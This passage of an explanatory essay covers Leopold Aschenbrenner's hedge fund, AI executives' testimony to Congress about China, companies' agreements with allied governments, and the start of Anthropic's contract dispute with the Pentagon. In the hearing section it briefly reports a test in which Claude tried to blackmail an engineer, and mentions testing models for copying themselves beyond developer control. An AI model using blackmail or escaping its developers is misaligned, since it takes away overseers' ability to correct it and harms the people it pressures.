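Aschenbrenner also stands to make money if he is right, through Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund he launched at the same time as the essays. Bloomberg's register of legal entities dates the fund's creation to 6 May 2024, four weeks before he published, so he had planned it before he knew how readers would respond. His early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

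The fund mostly invested in what the essays predicted would run short. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the fund's largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that it had bet on the data centre company CoreWeave. It also owned a large stake in Anthropic, where Aschenbrenner's fiancée, Avital Balwit, was Amodei's chief of staff.

By the summer the fund had grown to $45 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. With that much debt, a fall of a quarter in the value of its holdings would wipe out the capital, and in July some of the stocks it favoured fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner sold most of his public shares to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount. About $10 billion was left. Parmar,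 Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, reported that in August the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, sent subpoenas to banks about the fund's trading. They note that such an inquiry does not mean the fund itself is under investigation, and it may end without action.

The collapse was mainly a result of borrowing, so it is little evidence about whether AGI is near. The fund's profits are little evidence either, because investors can do well out of a building boom whether or not it leads to superintelligence. Even after July, the fund was up 88.5% for the first nine months of the year, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, a Hong Kong report on a letter to investors.

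The fund is better evidence of what Aschenbrenner believes. Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at Anthropic, told Fortune that Aschenbrenner was putting his money where his mouth was, and a spokesperson said that almost all his wealth was in the fund. But his investments don't show whether he believes the part of his argument about China. Companies that supply power and computing will profit if America builds many data centres, even if China never tries to race and a short lead turns out to be worth little.

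His investments give him a reason to want construction to continue. Outsiders can't measure that interest exactly, because the quarterly filings leave out short positions and most foreign shares. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reports that by the end of September he had bought back into data centre companies, including a $441 million stake in Australia's SharonAI. According to am730, he predicted in the letter that "a civilization of alien geniuses" would exist in 2028 unless somebody banned AI. A ban would ruin many of the companies he had just invested in.

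## What AI executives told Congress about China

Testimony to Congress is easier to study than the reception of Aschenbrenner's essays, because transcripts record both what witnesses asked for and how members replied. Between May 2023 and June 2025, Altman, Amodei, Wang, Clark, Eric Schmidt and Microsoft president Brad Smith testified at hearings where competition with China came up. They agreed that the United States should stay ahead, but they asked Congress for very different things.

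| Witness and hearing | On staying ahead of China | Main requests | Members' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 May 2023 | Clumsy regulation could let China move faster | A licensing agency, safety tests, outside audits | Most wanted an agency; Hawley preferred lawsuits |
| Wang, House Armed Services subcommittee, 18 July 2023 | China spends three times as much on AI | Better use of military data, more investment | Gallagher had already warned of a Chinese victory |
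| Amodei, Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | The US must keep its lead | A secure chip supply chain, testing and audits | Hawley worried about an invasion of Taiwan |
| Schmidt and Wang, House Energy and Commerce, 9 April 2025 | The US must reach superintelligence first (Schmidt) | More energy and chip factories (Schmidt); a national data reserve (Wang) | Guthrie had called the hearing because of a talk by Schmidt |
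| Altman and Smith, Senate Commerce, 8 May 2025 | The country whose technology spreads furthest will win (Smith) | Light rules, easier building and fundraising | Cruz agreed; Cantwell pressed for standards |
| Clark, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 25 June 2025 | The US can win, but winning is not enough | Chip controls, federal testing of models | Dunn and Krishnamoorthi feared losing control of AI |

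### Licences, tests and military data in 2023

Altman first testified when ChatGPT was less than six months old. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for regulation and suggested that the government consider licensing or registering AI models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted safety tests before release and international cooperation on the rules. He wrote that the United States should keep its lead and that developers should build AI "with democratic values in mind", but he did not mention China.

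Altman was more specific when senators questioned him, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, tests for dangerous abilities such as a model's ability to copy itself beyond its developer's control, and audits by independent experts. When Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold should be, Altman said that computing power would be the easiest measure, but that he would prefer to license models by their abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for small companies and open-source developers. Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing system could cover so broad a technology. Altman told her that the models of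 2023 did not need one, but that he wanted one for models approaching AGI.

Most of the senators liked the idea. Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants and was impatient with Christina Montgomery of IBM, who preferred rules for particular uses of AI to a new agency. Josh Hawley was less convinced. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

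Hawley was also the first person to mention China that morning, when he asked, before any witness had spoken, whether morality would keep pace with a technology that was developing in China as well as in America. Graham told Altman that international rules would never work unless they dealt with China, and Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would promote the values of the Communist Party. None of these senators argued that American rules might help China get ahead, but Altman did when Peter Welch asked him about the dangers of creating an agency. He replied that it might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". That was the only time he mentioned China by name in the hearing, which lasted nearly three hours.

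The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, made a similar argument soon afterwards. An open letter had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and Blumenthal opposed the pause because "we have adversaries that are moving ahead". He may have reached this view independently of Altman, since he had attended classified briefings on AI as a member of the Armed Services Committee. Altman also opposed the pause, but because he thought a model should have to pass safety standards, however long that took. He expected developers would one day find something that did require them to stop.

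At this stage Altman saw American control of chips mainly as a way to get cooperation. He told Durbin that the United States could use its power over the chip supply to set safety standards that other countries would have to accept, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

Wang's hearing two months later was about war. Its chairman, Wisconsin Republican Mike Gallagher, said in his opening remarks that the Chinese Communist Party would probably use AI "for evil" if it won, WisPolitics reported. Wang then told the subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into fighting fastest wins, and that AI was "China's Apollo project", according to Time. He said losing could mean giving up global influence and even democracy to China, Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* (2023) reported.

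Wang supported this by claiming that China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing AI. By Stanford's count, investors put more than three times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2022, so his ratio could only be right for government or military budgets. Wang wanted the Pentagon to make better use of its data and invest more in AI, and both changes could bring work to Scale AI.

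Amodei testified a week after Wang. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) described Anthropic as a company that wanted to lead by example on safety, but he told the senators that "private action is not enough". His main worry was that AI would soon help people make biological weapons. According to *The Future is Here*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, set up testing and audits for powerful new models, and fund research on how to measure what such models can do. Fox News reported that he explained the first request by saying America had to "maintain its lead" while keeping the technology from "bad actors". His requests combined the two policies that Anthropic still promotes, export limits and compulsory tests.

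Hawley asked about America's dependence on chips from Taiwan, which China might invade. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified beside Amodei, thought China's abilities in AI had been "slightly overstated" and that the United States, Britain and Canada were ahead of it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023). He acknowledged that China was investing heavily and was good at recognising voices and faces.

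### Power plants and lighter rules in 2025

By the spring of 2025, Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese AI look much closer to American AI. On 9 April, the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing about supplying AI with electricity. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, credited Schmidt for the hearing. In *Opening Statement*, Guthrie (2025) said he had heard Schmidt speak at the Library of Congress about *Genesis*, a book on AI that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, and had left thinking all of Congress should hear the talk.

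Guthrie's remark is rare direct evidence that a former technology executive put a subject on a committee's agenda. It doesn't show that Schmidt changed Guthrie's mind about policy. A week before the hearing, Axios (2025) was already reporting that both parties increasingly wanted to help American AI companies.

Schmidt told the committee that AI more intelligent than people could arrive within ten years, and added, "We need to get there first" (Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025)). He wanted the country to rebuild its chip manufacturing and produce energy "in all forms". He said companies were planning data centres that would use 10 gigawatts each, while an average American nuclear plant produces one. According to R&D World, David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, cited a projection that data centres could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028, compared with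 4.4% in 2023.

Five weeks earlier, Schmidt and Wang had themselves warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that trying to monopolise superintelligence would provoke sabotage. Building it first is different from monopolising it, but the Chinese government might resort to sabotage before it knew which one Washington intended.

Wang, who appeared with Schmidt, asked Congress to create a national AI data reserve, a central store of government data for all federal AI programmes (Akin Gump's *House E&C Convenes Hearing on the Future of AI Technology* (2025)). As in 2023, he wanted the government to do more with data, which was his company's business.

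Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The chairman, Ted Cruz, said that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that America had reached "a fork in the road", PBS reported. Cruz wanted to preserve entrepreneurial freedom and avoid European-style regulation. When he asked about requiring companies to get government approval before releasing AI, Altman called the idea disastrous, although he had proposed such a requirement for the most powerful models two years earlier.

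Altman still supported some rules. He told the senators that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked all four executives whether the country needed AI standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the transcript she published, *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave all said yes.

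Smith, by contrast, said that the main thing deciding whether America or China won would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, Cantwell also wanted American AI to spread abroad quickly, so both parties accepted that there was a race.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party invited Jack Clark to testify in June 2025. A week beforehand, its chairman, John Moolenaar, announced a hearing on America's edge "in the AI arms race" (*Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge*, 2025). Clark testified that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but he called winning "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because the country also had to make AI safe (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025).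 He told Semafor that China had an advantage in power capacity (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025).

Some members were more worried than Clark. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of AI breaking free of human control. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark answered that safety testing might reduce such risks. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Congress Asks Better Questions* includes the exchange and quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought no earlier discussion in Congress had taken AGI so seriously. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, later asked Clark in writing which international limits on military AI should be non-negotiable. Clark's reply, in *Questions for the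 Record* (2025), began with Anthropic's own commitment to reliable and steerable AI.

In 2026 companies' warnings also reached the committee through other people's testimony. On 16 April Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, cited OpenAI's February letter to the committee on "American-Led, Democratic AI" and an Anthropic post about Chinese distillation (Mahmood 2026).

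### Did Altman lead Congress or follow it?

At both hearings Altman asked for something the chairman already wanted, and his requests changed after the people in charge had changed. In 2023 Blumenthal called for compulsory testing and disclosure in his opening statement, before Altman testified, and Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the previous year. In 2025 Cruz announced that he was holding the hearing to "remove restraints" and "unleash American dominance", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety that January.

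This is good evidence that Altman followed the senators, but hearings are only the public part of lobbying. Blumenthal and Cory Booker both mentioned in 2023 that they had met Altman privately, and Altman wrote that he had discussed AI with Biden earlier that month. He may have helped to form the opinions that senators later expressed to him in public. OpenAI had also asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, nearly two months before Cruz's hearing. Even so, Altman's support was not enough to get Congress to create the licensing agency that Graham and Welch also supported.

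Altman could have changed his mind for good reasons. He had warned Welch about China, and DeepSeek had since made that danger look more serious. Anyone who thought Chinese companies were only a few months behind might reasonably worry more about delay. But he had wanted licences in 2023 because AI was becoming more powerful, and that reason was stronger by 2025, when AI was much more powerful.

OpenAI's interests had changed too. In 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified with Altman, warned that large companies could use regulation to keep out small ones. A licensing requirement might have protected OpenAI's position at that time, although Altman had asked for lighter rules for small firms. By 2025 the company was planning enormous data centres and had more to lose from delay. Competition with China does not explain Altman's answer about standards, because Smith was just as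 concerned about it and still wanted standards. Smith's company, Microsoft, was also one of OpenAI's largest investors.

### What "China must not win" leaves undecided

In 2023, Altman and Amodei both asked for tests and outside audits. Two years later, Altman cited competition with China to argue for lighter regulation, while Clark cited it to argue for chip controls and federal tests. In the summer of 2026, after Moonshot's success with Kimi K3, Amodei asked Washington to slow down China's AI and to require all models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. He made this case in a blog post and also opposed a ban on open-weight models, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing*.

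The witnesses disagreed partly because they meant different things by winning. Schmidt meant building superintelligence first, which makes every month of delay seem serious. Smith meant getting the rest of the world to use American products. His view is close to Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries gain most by spreading a technology, and if it is right, a short delay to the best model matters less than losing foreign customers. In 2023, Wang meant putting AI into the armed forces. The main obstacle to that is how the Pentagon buys and uses technology, which a rule about chatbots would hardly affect.

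Even people who agree with Schmidt need to work out how long a rule would delay releases. Altman told the senators in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. If the law had required American companies to wait six months before releasing each new model in 2026, their lead over Chinese companies, which was about six to eight months measured by release dates, would have fallen to two months at most. It would not have kept falling with each release, because a company can train its next model while it tests the last one. The actual reduction would also have been smaller, since companies already do some testing and Chinese developers cannot distil a model before they have access to it.

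The same rule would leave six to 18 months of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants. Amodei can ask for both chip controls and compulsory tests because the controls are supposed to provide time for the tests. But if the controls fail to lengthen the lead, he has to choose between the two, as Altman did.

The premise also doesn't determine how much danger is worth accepting to win. Dunn and Krishnamoorthi could accept that China was a threat and still worry that America might build something it could not control. Clark's phrase "necessary but not sufficient" acknowledges this concern but leaves open what the country should do if it must choose between being first and being safe.

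Beating China also would not settle how an American winner would use AI. In 2023 Gallagher claimed only that the free world would "at least have the chance" of using it for good. At Altman's first hearing, Booker worried that a few companies would control AI. Altman had assured the senators that a non-profit governed OpenAI, and his written statement added that binding commitments capped the profits of its investors and employees. Three days before he returned in May 2025, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control but that the profit caps would be removed. At the hearing Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked him about the reorganisation and the promises in OpenAI's charter (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025)).

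## Agreements with allied governments

Outside the United States, the companies have dealt mostly with ministries. Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed agreements with Britain, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, Singapore, Chile and others, and OpenAI has presented its agreements as a way to build "democratic AI". Most of the agreements require little of either side.

### What each kind of agreement commits the parties to

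Anthropic's memorandum of understanding with Australia sets out what the two sides hope to do together, but it is "not intended to have legal effect" (Australian Government, 2026). It gives the company no advantage in procurement, grants or regulation, and either side can end it.

Under a model-testing agreement, a company gives access to a model, often before its release, to government researchers, who tell the company what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and both also work with the UK's AI Security Institute. The agreements are voluntary. The testers learn things they could not find out from a published model, but they cannot stop a release.

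A purchase contract is binding, but it may not require the customer to buy anything. In October 2026 Anthropic signed one with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the American government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), agencies get 40% off, pay for what they use and have no minimum spend. The company estimates that the discount will save the government $1 billion, which implies purchases worth $2.5 billion at full price, or $1.5 billion after the discount.

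A data-centre deal is usually several agreements at once. A developer finances and builds the site, an AI company (the "offtaker") rents computing power there, and the host government helps with land, electricity or permits. If the country needs an American licence to import the chips, the US government is in practice a party too. The deal depends on how firmly the offtaker has committed to renting.

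### OpenAI for Countries

Stargate is a data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced with Trump in January 2025. On 7 May, the day before Altman returned to the Senate, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to extend Stargate abroad. It offered governments help with building data centres at home, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, continued work on security, and a start-up fund combining OpenAI's money with local capital. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate's global expansion "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI promised to coordinate with the US government and hoped for ten projects in the first phase.

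OpenAI had a commercial reason to do this, since, as Axios noted, its enormous investments would be more likely to pay off if it expanded abroad. But it presented the programme as a choice between political systems. *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), which OpenAI wrote for Europe that June, set democratic values against China's "autocratic version" of AI and recalled how America and Europe had built the world's financial system together. OpenAI's note on security listed three principles for the programme: building the coalition for American-built AI, extending OpenAI's own lead in technology, and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A European government that read both documents could reasonably ask whether the programme would make it a partner or a customer.

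### Britain's two memoranda

Little of this argument appears in the agreements Britain signed. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI in July. His Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published both.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) says the two sides want AI that fits "our societal values", but does not use the word "democratic". They planned to explore how AI could help people use government services online and to continue research on security risks. They also planned to look at securing the supply chain for advanced AI and to use Anthropic's data on Claude use to inform policy. Anthropic presented the agreement mainly as a way to improve public services.

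DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) uses the word "democratic" twice. The parties share a vision of a British AI industry "rooted in democratic values", and they may develop safeguards that uphold democratic values. The memorandum also uses "may" for most of its other plans, including new research facilities and OpenAI's part in the government's AI Growth Zones, which are areas set aside for data centres. It uses the word "sovereign" three times and does not mention China.

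Since the same minister signed both texts within about five months, the new wording may well have come from OpenAI, which had been promoting "democratic AI" since the spring. But British officials could also have drawn on principles that Britain and the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019, which ask AI developers to respect democratic values. Kyle himself talked about the health service, opportunity and economic growth when he announced the agreement with OpenAI.

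The memorandum with Anthropic led to paid work or something close to it. Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for job seekers. When OpenAI signed, officials were already using its GPT-4o model in Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to government consultations, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. OpenAI's plans for British infrastructure were less successful.

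### Stargate in Britain and Norway

In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) emphasises "sovereign" computing, meaning that OpenAI's models would run on machines in Britain for uses such as public services, finance and national security. It does not contain the word "democratic". OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later.

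OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. In a statement to ITPro, reported in *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, it blamed the cost of energy and regulation, and said it was still carrying out its commitments on public services. The pause stopped very little work, since OpenAI had named only one site, Cobalt Park in north-east England. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* found that nobody had applied for planning permission or started building data centres there.

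Stargate Norway, announced in July 2025, was also reported as a firmer commitment than OpenAI itself described. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to be an anchor customer of a new data centre near Narvik, in the far north. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI wrote only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker". Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026.

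A week after OpenAI paused the British project, Nscale said that Microsoft, which was not part of the original announcement, would rent more than 30,000 chips at Narvik from 2027. OpenAI told ITPro (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*) that it was going ahead in Norway and would get computing power there through Microsoft. Construction has continued. Fenstad (2026) reported in September, in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, that one contractor had agreements for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts, to be finished in 2027. Fenstad still named OpenAI as the site's customer. Norway is therefore likely to get a data centre, though OpenAI's direct commitment is smaller than the launch suggested.

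### Newer agreements, from Canberra to Santiago

Anthropic's agreements in Asia and the Pacific concentrate more on testing. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, and Amodei signed the Australian one in April 2026. The Australian text uses "democratic" twice. It describes Australia as a trusted Indo-Pacific partner with "robust democratic values", and it says the parties will explore ways of "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values" in the public service. The second passage goes further than anything in the British memoranda because it applies to how the models behave, though the text includes no way of checking whether they reflect those values.

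In its agreement with Australia, Anthropic said it would align its operations with the government's expectations for data-centre developers and that it intended to give local industry and researchers some access to its infrastructure. China doesn't appear in this text either, although the two sides hoped to make Australia a "trusted regional hub" for AI.

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore on safety, model evaluation, responsible use and incident response. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann said developers cannot always predict during training what a model will be able to do, so they need to work with safety institutes during development (UA.News, *Anthropic opens Singapore office and signs AI agreement*). Anthropic says more than 1,500 engineers and technical staff at GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's government systems, use its coding tool, though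 Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, cautions that the company's figures are its own. Singapore is a close partner of the United States, but the American research group Freedom House rates it only "partly free", so it would be an awkward member of a coalition of democracies.

OpenAI signed its first such agreement in Latin America with Chile on 17 November 2026. The agreement contains no commitment to invest or buy. A joint committee will meet monthly at first, choose public bodies to try the technology, and measure success by time saved, service quality and people's satisfaction, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026).

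Ximena Lincolao, the science minister who signed the agreement, said she wanted people far from the capital to have technologies "previously reserved for a few". She also hoped Chile would help shape the new era as well as take part in it. Her statement did not mention democracy or China, but the US Commerce Department supports the agreement through its American SI Exports Program, in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner".

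### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates became the first partner in OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". OpenAI planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, inside a five-gigawatt campus, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati AI company G42. According to Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*, Lehane described the project as a chance to develop AI within "democratic rails".

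The Emirates is an authoritarian state that bans political parties and has imprisoned critics of the government. It was also the first customer of OpenAI's programme, which the company had launched as an alternative to the AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for democratic AI* pointed out the contradiction, and experts who spoke to Computer Weekly doubted that AI delivered through the Emirates could uphold democratic values across Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

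Washington's justification was simpler. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argued that countries unable to buy American technology would buy Huawei's. In return, the Emirates had to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Both concessions were valuable, but neither limits how the Emirati government may use AI on its own residents.

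Some Emirati uses of AI are ordinary. The Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access* reported OpenAI's clarification that a promise of nationwide access to ChatGPT did not mean free personal subscriptions. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four more agreements with the company. Under one, officials will convert some government rules into a form that AI can apply when it checks applications for permits and certificates. The first trial concerns food imports, and officials will still make the final decisions, according to UA.News' *Abu Dhabi and OpenAI to launch machine-readable governance*. This may well improve how food imports are checked, but the same method could enforce rules on speech or assembly, and the people living under those rules cannot vote to change them.

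War has also put data centres in the Gulf in physical danger. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain in 2026. An executive at a state-owned AI company said in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped", and the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. But six people told Reuters that by September the Emirates was quietly revising its plans for the whole campus. Even someone who cares only about the lead over China has reason to worry about putting so much computing power within range of Iran.

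### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic opposed building large training centres in the Gulf, but it also needed capital. In July 2025 *Wired* reported that Amodei had told staff in a memo that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, and he wasn't pleased about it. But he thought the region could provide $100 billion or more, and that without this money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

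Amodei distinguished between owning shares and controlling computing power. A government with a huge data centre on its territory could seize the chips or threaten to cut off access, which a small shareholder with no board seat cannot do. The distinction is sound, but he acknowledged that a company hoping to raise more money has a reason to keep its investors happy. He also expected critics to call the decision hypocritical. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that had helped finance Stargate from the start, joined a later round in February 2026.

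The memo weakens Amodei's case for a coalition of democracies less than it might seem to, because he never claimed that democracies could pay for everything themselves. But it shows that competition between American companies can push them to accept terms they would prefer everyone to refuse. OpenAI has the same incentive. While it was signing the new agreements in Abu Dhabi, funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join its financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

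### Persuasion or investment

| Agreement | Where "democratic" appears | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Anthropic, February 2025 | Not in the text | Led to work on a GOV.UK assistant |
| Stargate UAE, May 2025 | OpenAI's announcement | First 200 megawatts nearly finished; wider campus under revision |
| Britain and OpenAI, July 2025 | Twice in the text | OpenAI says work on public services continues |
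| Stargate UK, September 2025 | Not in OpenAI's announcement | Paused since April 2026 |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice in the text | In its first year |
| Chile and OpenAI, November 2026 | Not in the minister's statement | Committee about to start work |

These agreements can be read as bringing the companies' view of AI into foreign ministries. The testing arrangements are the best evidence for this reading, because officials who work with the companies' researchers hear their forecasts. Under their memoranda with Anthropic, the British and Australian governments will also use the company's own data to help judge AI's effect on the economy. A ministry that learns about AI partly from its suppliers may come to share their opinion of how much is at stake.

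The British government already took advanced AI seriously before either memorandum. It had set up its safety institute in November 2023, more than a year earlier, around the time of an international summit to which it invited China. Neither the British nor the Australian memorandum commits the government to beating China or describes AI as a contest between political systems.

The other interpretation is that governments wanted investment and better services, and accepted whatever phrases came with them. British reactions to the Stargate pause support this. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* reports that Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson for science, called the pause a "wake-up call" and urged ministers to deal with energy prices and infrastructure gaps. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* described the pause as a blow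 to the prime minister's hope of making Britain a global centre for AI. Politicians who believed that democracy depended on building quickly had an obvious occasion to say so, but the published reactions are about jobs, electricity and copyright.

Governments have adopted at least one idea that the companies favour, the "stack". In their *Memorandum of Understanding*, the United States and Britain agree to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". Altman had used the word in the Senate a few months earlier and may have helped to spread it. But by then the Trump administration had made the idea official policy, and an ally negotiating with Washington had reason to adopt it whatever OpenAI thought.

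### Dependence

Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that officials who come to depend on a company's tools may favour it when they make policy. The two British memoranda don't create that dependence, because they leave the government free to buy from anyone, and it has worked with both companies. Dependence is more likely to grow from daily use, as civil servants build their work around one supplier's model and changing it becomes expensive.

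In explaining the Stargate pause, OpenAI complained about regulation, in particular British policy on copyright, a few weeks after the government had dropped its plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the British government, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI may have paused partly to press the government for clearer support. He also thought it was being careful with money before going public. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, called the explanation about regulation "laughable", because companies face similar copyright problems elsewhere in Europe. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes blamed the government's indecision and wanted an AI bill.

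Data centres in Britain would not have removed the dependence either, because Washington can restrict foreign access to American models, as it did in June 2026. A government protects itself better by making sure it can switch to another supplier, which costs less than a data centre. No company has offered to announce such a measure on a government's behalf.

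## When a company and its own government disagree

Advocates of a democratic lead in AI have to say what should happen if a democracy wants to use AI in a way they consider tyrannical. Altman's contrast between two futures did not cover this. Amodei addressed it in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, when his company was already arguing about it with the Pentagon.

### Limits on a democracy's own AI

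Amodei notes that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch a population of 16 million, and they still could not save the government. Amodei expects powerful AI to remove this check, because software could read everyone's messages, list the dissenters and fly armed drones with very few people involved. Democracies also depend on soldiers and officials who would refuse to turn against the public. He therefore ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the technology's possible abusers, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of smaller autocracies with large data centres and of AI companies.

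He still wants to arm democracies, since he sees no other way to resist autocracies. His rule is that they should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He therefore completely rejects mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda. He thinks fully autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI have legitimate uses, such as defending Taiwan, but he asks for extreme care with them and perhaps for oversight from outside the executive branch. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

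The rule leaves open who should apply it, and a government that wants to watch its citizens will usually say it is looking for spies or terrorists. To address this, Amodei would support a new civil liberties law or even a constitutional amendment. He thinks the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, would probably let the government record every conversation in a public place. Until now nobody could have listened to all those recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out each speaker's loyalties. In his June essay, he proposed specific safeguards of this kind for the United States and made similar ones a condition of joining his coalition. Without such laws, the main limits are the government's own policies and whatever a supplier can write into its contracts.

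### From a contract to a blacklist

Anthropic had written two such limits into its terms, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude. The two limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block a forbidden use.

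In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. Meanwhile, on 9 January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI services contract.

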